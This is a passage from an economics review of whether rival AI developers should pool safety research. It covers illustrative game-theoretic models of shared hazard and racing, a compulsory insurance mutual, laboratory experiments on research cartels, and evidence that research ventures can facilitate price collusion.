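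Shared hazard is the part of the damage from one developer's accident that falls on other developers. Trout mainly compares AI to nuclear power. After the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in 1979, the public and regulators turned against the whole American industry. The plant's owner sued the manufacturer, and when damning evidence about both began to come out, other plant owners pressed them to settle. Trout expects a severe AI accident to damage every developer's reputation in the same way. But when a careless developer causes an accident, its competitors bear most of that damage, so shared hazard alone doesn't make developers careful enough.

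### Two developers with a shared hazard

An invented example, not a published result, shows how shared hazard changes the earlier conclusions. Two developers put in s₁ and s₂ units of safety effort, and a share β of each one's results reaches the other. Developer 1's effective safety is

S₁ = s₁ + βs₂

and its payoff is

vS₁ − wS₂ + h(S₁ + S₂) − s₁²/2

Here *v* is what a developer gains from a unit of its own safety, and *w* is what it loses when its rival becomes safer and takes customers. *h* is the shared hazard, the harm that each developer avoids when either becomes safer. The last term is the cost of effort.

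A developer that decides alone chooses v + h − β(w − h) units of effort. With a joint budget, each does (1 + β)(v − w + 2h). The joint budget is larger whenever one developer's effort helps the other on balance, which requires

β > (w − h) / (v + h)

If *v* is 2, *w* is 1 and there is no shared hazard, the threshold is 0.5, as in the 1988 model. It falls to 0.25 if *h* is 0.4. Once *h* reaches 1, a safer rival is no longer a threat, and a joint budget raises effort no matter how little of the research leaks.

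The table gives the results for the four arrangements. The spillover is 0.2 unless the developers share everything.

| Arrangement | Effort each, h = 0 | Effective safety, h = 0 | Effort each, h = 0.4 | Effective safety, h = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 1.80 | 2.16 | 2.28 | 2.74 |
| Research cartel | 1.20 | 1.44 | 2.16 | 2.59 |
| Information-sharing venture | 1.00 | 2.00 | 1.80 | 3.60 |
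| Joint venture cartel | 2.00 | 4.00 | 3.60 | 7.20 |

The joint venture cartel is still the best arrangement. The research cartel still lowers effort because a spillover of 0.2 is below both thresholds, but the drop is small when the hazard is shared.

Shared hazard can make information sharing safer than independent research. With no shared hazard, developers that swap all their results cut their effort by 44%, and effective safety falls slightly. With a shared hazard of *h* = 0.4, they cut effort by 21%, but effective safety rises by almost a third. In this example, sharing on separate budgets leaves both developers safer than working alone once *h* passes about 0.06, but it lowers total effort until *h* reaches 1. Between those values, developers could truthfully report that sharing had made their models safer even though they had cut their safety budgets.

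A joint budget raises effort by the largest proportion for dangers that customers ignore. If safety neither wins nor loses customers, *v* and *w* are both zero, and a joint budget doubles effort at any spillover. With *h* at 0.4 and a spillover of 0.2, effort rises from 0.48 to 0.96. That is still less than half the effort each developer would make alone if customers cared.

Shared hazard doesn't stop free riding either. In the joint venture cartel with *h* at 0.4, each developer promises 3.6 units and earns 6.48. A developer that secretly did only 1.8 would earn 8.10, and its partner would earn 3.24. That is still more than the 2.33 each earns under independent research, so the partner might put up with some cheating.

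### What the example leaves out

The benefits of full sharing in the table are probably too large. The example adds up finished results, as the 1988 model does, so Amir's objection applies to it. Two teams that did the same work would gain nothing by exchanging it. The example also ignores the effort needed to understand a partner's findings, has only two developers, and leaves out prices. It omits harm to the public, so even the joint venture cartel would do less safety work than society would want.

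Pooling safety research is less attractive when the work also raises capability. Trout counts reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgments of its answers, as safety research, but developers also rely on it to make their products useful. Suppose each unit of effective safety also improves the product enough to add 0.5 to its developer's payoff and take 0.5 from the rival's. With *h* at 0.4, a joint budget then raises effort only if the spillover is above 0.38, up from 0.25. If the extra capability also makes accidents worse and lowers *h* by 0.2, the threshold becomes 0.48. Rivals should therefore find it easier to pool tests for dangerous behaviour than training methods that also make a better assistant.

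The example's biggest omission is speed. Its developers can only do more or less safety work, but a real developer can also use better safety methods to justify releasing a stronger AI system sooner. The developer may then be no safer than before, and the shared research will have led to faster progress instead. Models of AI racing let developers choose their speed, but most of them simplify safety research.

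### Speed and the prize for arriving first

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, credits Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman with showing in 2016 how the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe. In their model, developers choose only once. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (2020) uses a repeated game in which two teams choose safe or unsafe development in each round, and unsafe teams move faster. A disaster in that game harms only the teams that took the risk, while the more recent models assume that it harms everyone.

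*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of tasks. In the model, adding firms shifts the industry's resources towards speed and makes catastrophe more likely when AGI arrives. Once there are more than a certain number of firms, they race even though each expects AGI to leave it worse off. Dziuda, quoted by UChicago Harris (2026), explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it raced, so it may as well try to win.

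This matters for joint research because a venture that ends duplicate safety work frees resources at every member firm. In Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, more resources per firm always bring AGI sooner. Whether they also make it more dangerous depends on the number of firms. According to the university's account, extra resources can improve safety when there are few firms. A venture among three developers could therefore reduce risk, while the same savings spread among ten would mostly speed up development. The model doesn't include a joint venture, though, so this is an inference from how it treats resources.

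Gan's numerical model has three developers racing from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer chooses how much of its computing power to spend on capability research. Safety research gets a fixed 5%, and customers get the rest. Finishing earlier improves a developer's odds of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys what all three stood to earn. The risk of catastrophe rises with capability and with the pace of progress, and falls as safety knowledge builds up.

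| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three developers racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule that maximises their joint payoff | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

Gan assumed the first row rather than estimating it. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that racing developers would choose a 50% risk. The other rows follow from these assumptions. If racing instead carries a 25% risk, a common rule lowers the risk to about 4%.

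The two regimes differ because a racing developer requires a much larger reduction in hazard before it will wait. In the baseline, it accepts another month's delay only if waiting lowers the cumulative hazard by at least 0.083 (a 75% probability of catastrophe corresponds to a hazard of 1.39). Under a common rule, a reduction of 0.0025 is enough to justify the delay. Most of the difference comes from the prize, because a developer that waits gives its rivals a better chance of winning it. A smaller part arises because each developer counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds.

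Publishing every capability finding at once would remove both causes. All the developers would work from one shared frontier, so nobody could get ahead, and each one's research would move everyone closer to the danger. In Gan's model they then slow to the pace of the common rule without any agreement on speed. The same mechanism makes the information-sharing venture perform badly in the Kamien, Muller and Zang model, because less research there means higher prices. With capability research, doing less means less danger.

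When developers compete partly on safety, sharing every safety result can likewise reduce safety research, as in the example. Gan's result applies only to capability findings and requires that they be published in full and immediately. A delay brings back part of the race. Developers would also keep some work private, and foreign rivals could read what the others publish.

### When safety research improves, developers may speed up

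Gan also raises the safety share required of every developer but lets each choose its own speed. When developers must spend 25% of computing power on safety instead of 5%, racing developers raise capability research from 50% to 75%, and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 53.6%. With the same safety share and a common rule on speed, the probability is 4.1%. In this model, audits and safety pledges that don't limit speed, such as the White House Accord of September 2026, can therefore lower risk but do not slow the race.

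A joint venture might instead make each hour of safety research more productive, by ending duplication or spreading good methods. If safety research yielded 25% more knowledge and developers kept their old speed, the risk would fall from 75% to 63%. But in the model, developers respond by raising capability research to 61% of computing power, so the risk falls only to 66%. Across the improvements Gan tests, going faster cancels 26% to 34% of the reduction in risk. Testing the methods alone would therefore overstate how much pooling reduces risk.

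Gan's model cannot be used to determine whether pooling would raise safety effort, because it treats effort as fixed. It also leaves out the revenue that real developers need from serving customers, so a developer free to choose its effort in the model would move all its customer computing into safety.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) seems to reach a more hopeful conclusion, that faster safety progress makes restraint easier. In the model, two firms choose how fast to develop, from a pause to full speed, and can watch each other and respond. A safety threshold rises at a fixed rate *g*, measured as a fraction of full speed. Once the leading firm's capability passes the threshold, a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible.

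A firm's own progress raises its profits at a rate α, and its rival's progress lowers them at a rate δ. Suppose the chance of disaster per unit of time is a constant λ whenever capability is above the threshold. Fudenberg and Koh then find that

- if λ is below (1 − g)(α − δ), the firms race and cannot sustain restraint
- if λ is between that value and (1 − g)α, either racing or restraint can last
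- if λ is above (1 − g)α, restraint can last and permanent racing cannot.

When α is 2, δ is 1 and safety advances at half of full speed (*g* = 0.5), these limits are 0.5 and 1, so firms facing a danger of λ = 0.3 race. If better research raises *g* to 0.9, the limits drop to 0.1 and 0.2, and the same danger now supports restraint.

The two models agree more than they seem to, because in both, some of the benefit of faster safety research goes into faster capability development. Firms that hold back in Fudenberg and Koh's model advance at the speed of safety research, so when it speeds up, they develop faster and give up less growth. Gan's common rule likewise allows more capability research when safety research becomes more productive. The models differ in what holds developers back, which in Gan's is either a common rule that binds all of them or full publication of capability findings,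 and in Fudenberg and Koh's is each firm's expectation of how the other will respond. Fudenberg and Koh take the rate of safety progress as given, so their model doesn't show whether rivals would pay to raise it.

In the middle range, both firms would prefer restraint, but neither can bring it about by slowing down alone if the other always races. Talking to each other could help, even if they share no research. Hidden progress makes restraint harder, since a firm can build a lead before its rival notices. Some dangers support restraint only if the delay before firms see each other's models is short enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest outside evaluators who watch internal development as one way to shorten that delay.

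Greater danger doesn't always lead to restraint, however. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes nearly everything, and finds that the size of the catastrophe does not affect the decision to wait. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms that are behind still earn profits, so they have something to protect. The models disagree because they make different assumptions about how much a developer in second place can expect to keep.

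### Insurance as a compulsory joint venture

A research joint venture leaves developers free to stay out, cut their own safety teams and race each other. Trout proposes a form of cooperation that they could not decline. The law would require the few companies at the frontier to carry about $2 billion or more of insurance against specified catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure or harm from biological weapons. A developer could not meet the requirement through a subsidiary that insures only its parent.

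Trout expects, based on conversations with insurers, that the market will stop offering such cover somewhere above $500 million. The government would therefore encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders, and would threaten to make the insurance industry cover them at higher premiums if they didn't. A mutual would want to prevent losses, and safety research is one way to do it. Because the mutual would probably insure every frontier developer, no competing insurer would benefit from its research. Trout concludes that forcing developers into the mutual would essentially force them into a joint venture on safety research. Developers could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear companies have lent them to their own safety institute.

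Pooling losses doesn't by itself make anyone more careful. In the example without shared hazard, suppose a developer gains 2 from each unit of its own safety, and 0.8 of that comes from avoiding accident losses. If a mutual splits those losses equally, *v* falls to 1.2 and *h* rises to 0.4. Each developer, deciding alone, then cuts its effort from 1.80 to 1.48 because its partner now pays half of its losses. The mutual has to make up for this by inspecting its members, charging riskier ones more, or paying for research they would not do alone.

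Premiums could also discourage speed, which a research venture cannot do. Trout concedes that insurers would struggle to measure how careful each developer is, but thinks they could charge by the scale of its operations. *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes that developers pool computing power and data through an intermediary and pay a fee set to cover the extra risk of catastrophe from the faster progress that pooling allows. Developers would use the intermediary only if direct deals were costly to arrange and the benefit of pooling exceeded the fee.

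Trout has a commercial interest in the subject as an employee of the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which insures AI products but did not fund the research. The nuclear precedent is also mixed. Three Mile Island's operator already had liability insurance from an investor-owned insurer at the time of the accident. The industry formed its mutual afterwards, and the mutual operated alongside a federal regulator that could revoke licences, so the mutual's record doesn't isolate the effect of insurance.

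A mutual might also do less research than Trout hopes. It would have little reason to fund new ways of building AI that had no bearing on its members' current products. And if courts judge a developer's care by what the rest of the industry does, research that raises the industry's standard can increase the claims the mutual has to pay. Trout therefore prefers strict liability, under which a developer pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful.

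## Laboratory experiments on cooperation in research

The models assume that firms calculate the best plan and expect their rivals to do the same. Company data are a poor test of this, because nobody observes the spillover directly and firms partly determine it through the research they choose. Economists have therefore also tested the models in experiments with students. Each student runs a firm and earns real money in proportion to its profits, while a computer simulates the buyers. The experimenter sets the spillover, knows every cost and records every decision.

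This is especially useful for studying prices. An antitrust authority that sees a high price often can't tell whether high costs or collusion caused it. An experimenter can calculate the price that competing sellers would charge and compare it with the price the students set.

### Working alone, talking and signing contracts

In 1988, Isaac and Reynolds tested whether leakage discourages research. Students paid a fixed price for each draw from a container of numbered balls, and drawing the number 10 counted as an innovation. They drew more balls when they could keep more of the reward, and each student drew more in a small group than in a large one. *Public Subsidies and Cooperation in R&D Activities*, a survey of such experiments by Acconcia, Beraldo and colleagues, reports that both results fit the theory.

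The survey also describes a 2005 experiment by the economist Sigrid Suetens, who tested the 1988 model of d'Aspremont and Jacquemin. Pairs of students chose research budgets for 27 rounds. She fixed their output at the level the model predicts, so only research could vary, and set the spillover at either 0 or 1. Some pairs had no contact. Others could exchange non-binding messages about how much research they intended to do. A third group could sign binding contracts to do equal amounts.

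Pairs of students who had no contact with each other did more research when nothing leaked than when everything did, as the model predicts. When everything leaked, pairs with contracts did the amount of research that maximises joint profit, consistently more than pairs without contact.

When everything leaked, pairs that could only exchange messages also came close to the joint-profit level, although in theory a promise that nobody can enforce shouldn't change what a firm does. When nothing leaked, they did about as much research as rivals would. Suetens reports the same pattern in *Voluntary R&D cooperation in experimental duopoly markets*. According to Acconcia and colleagues, her explanation is that sending messages led students to see the game as cooperative. Talk may therefore help AI developers cooperate more than the models predict, at least on safety findings that would soon reach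 rivals anyway. But cooperating is easier for two students who face each other for 27 rounds than for several companies.

### Research contracts and prices

The two-stage models assume that firms that cooperate on research still compete fully for customers. Suetens (2008), *Does R&D cooperation facilitate price collusion?*, tested this by letting students set prices as well. At Tilburg University, 114 students played in pairs as anonymous sellers of similar but not identical products, and each pair stayed together for 35 rounds. Students set a new price every round and a new research level every five rounds. In 31 of the 57 pairs, either student could propose a binding contract for both to do the same amount of research. Students could not make agreements about prices, and they could communicate only through contract proposals.

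The spillover was again 0 or 1 and a contract served as the joint budget, so the experiment covered all four arrangements in the Kamien, Muller and Zang model. Suetens also made research twice as expensive when everything leaked, which addresses Amir's objection to the 1988 model. For products this similar, the threshold under Hinloopen's formula is a spillover of 0.43, so a contract should reduce research when nothing leaks and raise it when everything does.

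The table compares the averages with the predictions. The fourth column applies Suetens's price formula to the students' average research. The two rows with contracts include rounds in which a pair did not sign one.

| Arrangement | Predicted research per seller | Actual research per seller | Price competing sellers would charge at those costs | Actual price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent research | 17.4 | 19.9 | 83.4 | 94.3 |
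| Research cartel possible | 9.5 | 20.1 | 83.3 | 103.2 |
| Information-sharing venture | 4.8 | 10.6 | 82.4 | 93.5 |
| Joint venture cartel possible | 10.0 | 17.4 | 72.2 | 93.5 |

The information-sharing venture did much better than the theory predicts. Each seller did about twice the predicted amount of research and, with the other's results, cut its unit cost by 21.2, slightly more than independent sellers did. In theory, sellers in the venture cut costs only about half as much as independent sellers. Slightly high prices explain little of this gap, because even full price collusion would raise the predicted research only to 6.5. Free riding was weaker than in the model.

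When all research leaked, contracts increased it from 10.6 to 17.4 per seller, which lowered each seller's unit cost by a further 13.6. Competing sellers would have cut their prices by about 10, but the students charged 93.5 on average with or without contracts, so buyers gained nothing from the extra research. When nothing leaked, contracts left average research almost unchanged and the price rose by about 9.

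Suetens measured collusion on a scale from 0, the competitive price given the research a pair had done, to 1, the price that maximises their joint profit.

| | Nothing leaks | Everything leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts not available | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Contracts available, none signed | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Contract signed | 0.49 | 0.41 |

These are averages, and Suetens doesn't report what share of pairs colluded. An average of 0.49 could mean that every pair colluded halfway, or that half colluded fully and the rest not at all. The standard deviation across pairs was about 0.3, which suggests something in between.

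Pairs with a signed contract colluded more than pairs that had no contracts available (p = 0.004). But pairs that trust each other may be more likely both to sign contracts and to keep prices high. Suetens partly addressed this by showing that the same 20 pairs colluded more in rounds with a contract than in rounds without one, though a pair might sign only while it was getting on well.

A better check is to compare all pairs that could sign contracts with all pairs that couldn't, because students didn't choose their group. Using the averages in the first table, the price was about 11 above the competitive level for pairs that couldn't sign and 20 or 21 above it for pairs that could. The collusion measure rises from about 0.2 to 0.37, which is a smaller effect than in the signed rounds alone but still a large one. Suetens did not report a significance test for this comparison.

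One reason a research contract would raise prices is that students had much more to gain from prices than from research. Joint research budgets could raise their profits by 3 to 9%, while joint pricing could raise them by 29 to 39%. Suetens suggests that a contract may also have signalled goodwill. When all research leaks to the rival, a seller that promises a lot of it is helping the rival, and may expect the rival to keep its price high in return. Students signed more contracts when all research leaked, and promised more research than would maximise joint profit.

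Failing to agree may have had the opposite effect. In the last round of each five-round block, pairs that had the option of a contract but failed to agree on one charged lower prices than pairs that never had the option. Suetens thinks the partners who failed to agree may have been punishing each other.

The long relationship between partners explains only part of the result. Suetens ran another version with 30 students who changed partners every five rounds, with full leakage and contracts available. They colluded less than fixed pairs, but still colluded more when they had signed a contract. The evidence is thin because the students formed only five independent groups, too few for her test to produce a p-value below 0.063.

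### How large the effect might be outside the laboratory

Suetens calls her result a minimum, because real research partners meet in person and have many more ways to reach an understanding. The students in her experiment also knew when the game would end, and collusion dropped in the last round, whereas companies seldom know which deal with a rival will be their last.

Her 2008 result may overstate the danger in industries where firms compete mainly on how much they can supply, because the sellers in her experiment chose prices. Suetens and Potters, in *Bertrand colludes more than Cournot*, argue from earlier experiments that tacit collusion is often much stronger when sellers choose prices than when they choose quantities.

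Engel's *An Experimental Contribution to the Revision of the Guidelines* uses data from many experiments to examine when research agreements are likely to encourage collusion. The risk is higher if the products are close substitutes, if firms can't expand capacity quickly, if they can communicate and if they are experienced. Engel considers communication and experience very likely outside the laboratory. He found no increase in risk where buyers have bargaining power. AI developers talk to each other and need time to build data centres, so they meet at least two of the conditions for higher risk, though large corporate customers may have some bargaining power.

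In *Spillovers from legal cooperation to non-competitive prices*, Hinloopen, Martin and colleagues studied whether legal cooperation in one market raises prices in another. Their theory predicts that this is most likely when competition is moderate, and their experiments support the prediction. The cooperation they studied wasn't joint research, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that restricting a safety venture to topics unrelated to products might not prevent the habit of cooperation from spreading.

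### Partners that leave near the finish

A venture may also fail because a member leaves once it has a chance to win alone. Damiano Silipo's *The Evolution of Cooperation in Patent Races* (2005) tested this with two firms that build up knowledge over several periods until one can patent an innovation. They can share the costs, but either can leave the venture in any period. They share the market if they finish while still cooperating, but if they are working separately and finish at the same time, a random draw picks one winner.

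Suppose a patent is worth 100 to a firm that holds it alone, and the last step costs 20. If two firms race, each has an even chance of winning and expects to net 30. If they finish together, each pays 10. When competition is weak, each then earns 45 in the market and nets 35, so they remain partners. When competition is strong, each earns only 15 and nets 5, so they split up before the last step. Earlier in the race, they can still share costs without giving up the chance to hold the patent alone.

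According to Acconcia and colleagues, Silipo's students behaved much as this reasoning suggests. He varied the prize to represent weak or strong competition. When the prize was high, pairs were more likely to cooperate throughout and made more joint discoveries. For AI developers, this would mean that a venture on early safety research may hold together well and still be little guide to whether the same companies will cooperate just before a major release. However, the experiment had only one kind of research, whereas developers could keep a safety venture going while they race on capability.

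### Paying rivals to cooperate

Acconcia, Beraldo and colleagues (2022), in *Public subsidies and cooperation in research and development*, extended Suetens's 2005 design with 120 students in Prague. In each of 25 rounds, a student had 200 units of money and could invest any of it in a chance to invent a new product. A sole inventor earned 1,000 units. If both students had the product, each earned 100, 450 or 700, depending on how strongly the experimenters made them compete. The chance that a rival would copy the invention, called the spillover, was either 20% or 80%. If both students wanted to cooperate, they could agree on a joint budget, split the cost and share the product, as in a joint venture cartel. Partners changed at random every round, so nobody could build a reputation.

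The higher spillover raised the share of students willing to cooperate by 10 percentage points, while moving from the strongest to the weakest competition raised it by 40 points. Competition therefore affected willingness to cooperate more than spillover did, at least over the ranges tested. The higher spillover also cut average investment by about a quarter of the money students had.

In half the sessions, the experimenters paid each partner a subsidy of 30 units per agreement from rounds 7 to 21. In the two markets where theory predicted that this would be enough to bring about cooperation, willingness to cooperate rose by 36 points, and it fell again when the payments stopped. But partners in the subsidised sessions invested less than students who worked alone. In one of the two markets, the gap widened by a further 6 points while the subsidy lasted. Some of the lower investment could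 be a saving, since one joint project replaced two separate ones, but it is a poor result for a government that wants more research.

In a third market, the subsidy was too small to make cooperation worthwhile, but the students cooperated more anyway. Acconcia and colleagues suggest that the students took the payment as a sign that cooperating was the right choice. Government support for joint AI safety research could similarly persuade developers to sign up without giving them any reason to spend more.

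### What students playing firms can tell us about AI developers

The participants were students rather than managers, and they earned little, between 11.5 and 30.5 euros for two hours in the 2008 experiment. That makes it risky to apply the size of any effect to firms, but the direction is more reliable when the theory had predicted no effect. If anonymous students with a calculator and no chance to speak charge higher prices when they have a research contract, economists can't assume that firms will keep research cooperation separate from pricing.

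The contracts are a bigger limitation. The computer enforced them perfectly, and each student saw the other's research level once both had decided. Nobody could send weaker staff or hide results, so contracts in the laboratory probably increase research more than real ones would. Students also knew exactly how research affects costs or the chance of success. AI developers don't know how much a given amount of research will improve safety, which makes it harder to agree on a budget and to tell bad luck from shirking.

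All the cooperation experiments above also used pairs. An agreement between two firms is easier to monitor than one among five, and neither firm can stay out and leave the venture to others. The results therefore can't show whether a larger group would form or hold together.

None of these experiments included a shared hazard. An experimenter could add one by giving each round a chance of a disaster that wipes out both students' profits for that round, and lowering that chance as either student does more safety research. Comparing contracts with and without this risk would test whether shared danger makes rivals do more research together and whether it makes them more willing to slow down together.

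## Joint research and collusion in prices

Students in Suetens's experiment charged more when they had a research contract. Economists have looked for signs of the same behavior among American firms that registered research ventures after 1984.

### How a venture can hold a price agreement together

Sellers who agree to keep prices high can't ask a court to enforce the agreement. They have to learn each other's plans, notice when someone undercuts the agreed price, and make undercutting unprofitable. Regular contact in a research venture helps with the first two.

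Some members of research ventures have exchanged information about prices. Michelle Sovinsky's *Do Research Joint Ventures Serve a Collusive Function?* cites a 1990 case about six oil companies with overlapping ventures, which shared price information through direct contacts, press releases and posted prices. In a later case, Samsung, Hynix, Infineon and Elpida, which had also belonged to research ventures, pleaded guilty to fixing the price of memory chips and paid more than $732 million in fines. But neither case proves that the ventures made the collusion possible, since companies in a concentrated industry also meet at trade associations and conferences.

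Duso, Röller and Seldeslachts (2010), in *Collusion through Joint R&D*, review theories of how research ventures might help partners collude. One argument, which they credit to Miyagiwa (2009), is that sharing results makes partners' costs more equal. Suppose one bakery makes loaves for 20 cents and its rival for 40. Buyers go to whichever is cheaper, and the price in cents is again 100 minus the number of loaves sold. The low-cost bakery can charge just under 40, sell 60 loaves and earn about 1,200 cents a round. If the two agreed on a price and split the customers equally, the low-cost bakery would earn at most 800, so it has no reason to agree. If both had costs of 20, a price war would earn them nothing and an agreement would earn each of them 800.

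A venture can also give firms more to lose from undercutting each other. The economist Stephen Martin showed in 1995 that firms can sustain higher prices if cheating on the price also ends their research partnership. A similar argument applies to firms that compete in several markets, where undercutting in one risks a price war in all of them.

To see how this works, suppose that both bakeries have costs of 40. If they compete on price, they sell at cost and earn nothing. If both charge 70, they sell 30 loaves between them and earn 450 each. A bakery that charges 69 instead takes every customer and earns almost 900 that round. Its rival then cuts its own price, and neither earns anything from loaves again. Cheating therefore brings in an extra 450 once and costs 450 in every later round. If a cent next round is worth δ cents today, the price agreement lasts when

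450 ≤ 450 × δ/(1 − δ)

which means that δ must be at least 0.5.

Now suppose that the bakeries also run a joint laboratory and license its discoveries to bakeries in other towns, which earns each of them *v* cents a round. If cheating on the price of loaves also closes the laboratory, the condition becomes

450 ≤ (450 + *v*) × δ/(1 − δ)

or δ ≥ 450/(900 + *v*). The table gives the lowest value of δ at which the agreement lasts, with the same calculation for larger groups.

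| Venture profit per bakery, per round | Two bakeries | Three bakeries | Five bakeries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.80 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.72 |
| 300 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.60 |

Price agreements are harder to sustain with more sellers, because each seller can take more customers by undercutting the others and has a smaller share of the joint profit to lose. A valuable research venture can offset this. For example, three bakeries that share a laboratory worth 300 a round to each can collude as easily as two bakeries without one.

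The venture makes no difference to bakeries patient enough to collude without it, or to those too impatient to collude even with it. The threat to close the laboratory also has to be believable. Closing a profitable laboratory hurts both owners, so after a price war they might prefer to keep it open. Martin also assumed that a contract can make each partner do its share of the research. If it can't, the partners need some of the threat of closure to stop each other from shirking, which leaves less of it to deter price cuts.

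### When research partners charge less

*R&D cooperation and product market competition* (Cabral, 2000) drops the assumption that contracts can enforce research, and finds that a research agreement can sometimes lower prices. In the model, two firms sell the same product, and neither can see how much research the other does. Both benefit equally from any discovery. Each firm's reason to do research is the extra profit it would earn after a discovery. Firms that already charge the monopoly price have less to gain, so each may leave the work to the other.

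Suppose two colluding bakeries each earn 450 cents a round, and a new recipe would permanently raise this to 530. Looking for it costs each bakery 100 cents a round. They have a 50% chance of finding it in any round if both look and a 10% chance if only one does. The discount factor δ is 0.8. If both always look, each bakery's expected earnings have a present value of 2,350 cents, but a bakery can raise its own to 2,354 by skipping one round while the other looks. Both therefore stop looking and get 2,250. If they instead lower their price so that each earns 442.5 a round before research costs until they find the recipe, neither gains by skipping, and each can expect about 2,338.

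This price is low only compared with the monopoly price, and the bakeries return to the monopoly price once they have the recipe. They need the discount only because they can't enforce the research agreement. If the government made research agreements enforceable, the bakeries would do the same research and raise their price at once. Cabral says these results are possible but not inevitable, and that he has little evidence either way.

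Other theorists also disagree with Martin. Sovinsky mentions Lambertini, Poddar and Sasaki (2002), who find that developing a product jointly can make collusion less stable, and Levy (2012), who argues that restricting ventures would do little to stop tacit collusion if firms could still share technology in other ways, such as licensing. Theory alone therefore can't settle whether ventures raise prices.

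### Market share as a sign of collusion

Economists rarely have reliable figures for firms' prices and costs, so Duso and colleagues used market share instead. If a venture only lowers its members' costs, they sell more and outsiders sell less. If members only collude, they sell less to push up the price, and outsiders sell more. For example, three bakeries compete on quantity, and each has costs of 40. Two of them form a venture, and none of its research leaks to the third.

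| What the two members do | Members' loaves | Third bakery's loaves | Members' share | Price (cents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 | 15 | 67% | 55 |
| Save 8 cents a loaf | 38 | 11 | 78% | 51 |
| Collude on output | 20 | 20 | 50% | 60 |
| Save 8 cents and collude | 25 | 17 | 59% | 57 |

In this model, buyers are worse off when members' share falls, so a falling share is a sign of collusion. But members can collude without losing share. If the recipe saved more than 15 cents a loaf, colluding members would gain share and the price would be lower than before the venture, though still higher than if they had competed. The test also works only when some firms are outside the venture, so it can't detect collusion by an entire industry.

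The two members in the third row each earn 200, compared with 225 if they do nothing, because the third bakery takes many of the customers they give up. Collusion by part of an industry is profitable only if the group is large enough. Duso and colleagues therefore recorded whether each firm had joined a venture and how many of its competitors it met across all its ventures. In 1999 Chevron met at most five of its 31 competitors in any single venture, but nine across all of them.

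The study started with all 785 ventures registered under the American notice system between 1985 and 1999, and used financial accounts that were available for 1,013 of their 5,755 member businesses. It compared these members with 9,597 companies in the same industries that were outside the ventures. It counted two firms as competitors if their main business fell in the same narrow category of the official industry classification.

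In this sample, venture members had almost eight times the assets of other firms and about 40 times as many patents. Successful innovators may both join ventures and gain customers, which would make ventures look better than they are. Duso and colleagues therefore compared each firm's market share with its own past share, and allowed for its research spending and industry conditions. They also used earlier patents and firm size to predict which firms would join, and estimated the effect of ventures from the predicted part of membership. This works only if patents don't affect market share in some other way. As a check, they looked at industries without ventures and found that patents had no significant effect on market share.

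The table shows the estimated change in a firm's market share over three years.

| Type of membership | Change in share (percentage points) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Any venture | +0.2 | 0.6 |
| Ventures with no competitors | +3.4 | 2.0 |
| Ventures with at least one competitor | −0.2 | 0.6 |
| Meets few competitors (2% of them on average) | +0.4 | 0.8 |
| Meets a moderate number (9%) | −0.9 | 0.5 |
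| Meets many (39%) | −2.8 | 1.4 |

Firms that met many competitors had an average market share of 16%, so a loss of 2.8 points is about a sixth of their sales. In a further estimate, firms began to lose share once they met more than 18% of their competitors, and 198 of the 678 firms that had joined ventures with competitors passed that level at some point. The journal version, *Collusion through joint R&D* (2014), also finds that large networks of competitors are the problem.

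The estimates aren't precise. The gain from ventures without competitors is only 1.7 standard errors from zero, so it isn't significant in the usual two-sided test at the 5% level, although Duso and colleagues mark it as significant at that level. The loss for firms that meet many competitors just passes the test.

A loss of market share could also mean that large ventures are badly run. Duso and colleagues reply that firms with medium or large networks of non-competitors gained share, so size alone can't be the cause. But ventures between competitors may be harder to manage, because competitors have more reason to withhold know-how from each other. The decline might also have come first, with established firms joining many ventures together after they began losing customers to newcomers. Duso and colleagues think it unlikely that a hidden cause would help firms in one kind of venture and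 hurt those in another. But a struggling industry leader has more reason to partner with competitors than with firms in unrelated businesses, so this isn't conclusive either.

The hardest alternative to rule out is that members cut back their research, not their output. The 1988 model predicts this when members set a joint research budget and little research leaks between firms. Members would then reduce their costs more slowly and lose customers to outsiders without ever discussing prices. Controlling for each firm's research spending removes some of this effect, but reported spending is a poor measure of what the research achieves. Buyers lose in both cases, so the study is better evidence of harm to buyers than of price-fixing.

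The 18% level would be a poor guide for frontier AI. A developer with four competitors would exceed it by working with just one of them, whereas half of the industries in the study had more than 34 firms.

### What happened when confessing became easier

Sovinsky studied why firms join ventures rather than what happens afterwards. She first circulated the work with Eric Helland, and the final version appeared in 2022. Since 1978, the US Department of Justice has offered leniency to companies that confess to price-fixing, but few used the offer until the department revised it in 1993. Under the revised policy, the first company to confess escaped prosecution automatically if no investigation had begun, and could still escape it if one had. Its directors and employees were also protected. In 1994 the department extended the offer to individuals who came forward on their own. Applications rose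 from about one a year to more than one a month.

A conspirator now had more reason to confess and more reason to fear that a partner would confess first. In the repeated game, this raises the gain from cheating and makes a price agreement harder to sustain. The benefits of joint research didn't change, so leniency should have made no difference to how many firms joined ventures if they joined only for the research. If some joined partly to collude, fewer should have joined after 1993.

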